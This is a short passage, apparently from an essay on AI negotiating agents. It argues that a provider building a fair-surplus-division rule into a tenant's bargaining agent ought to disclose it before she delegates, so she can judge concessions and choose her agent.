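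A rule that requires a fair division of the surplus is much harder to apply, because the agent would have to estimate both sides' reservation values, which each side has a reason to hide. If a provider builds in such a rule, it should tell the tenant before she delegates. Otherwise she can't tell a deliberate concession from poor bargaining, or decide whether to accept the rule or choose another agent.
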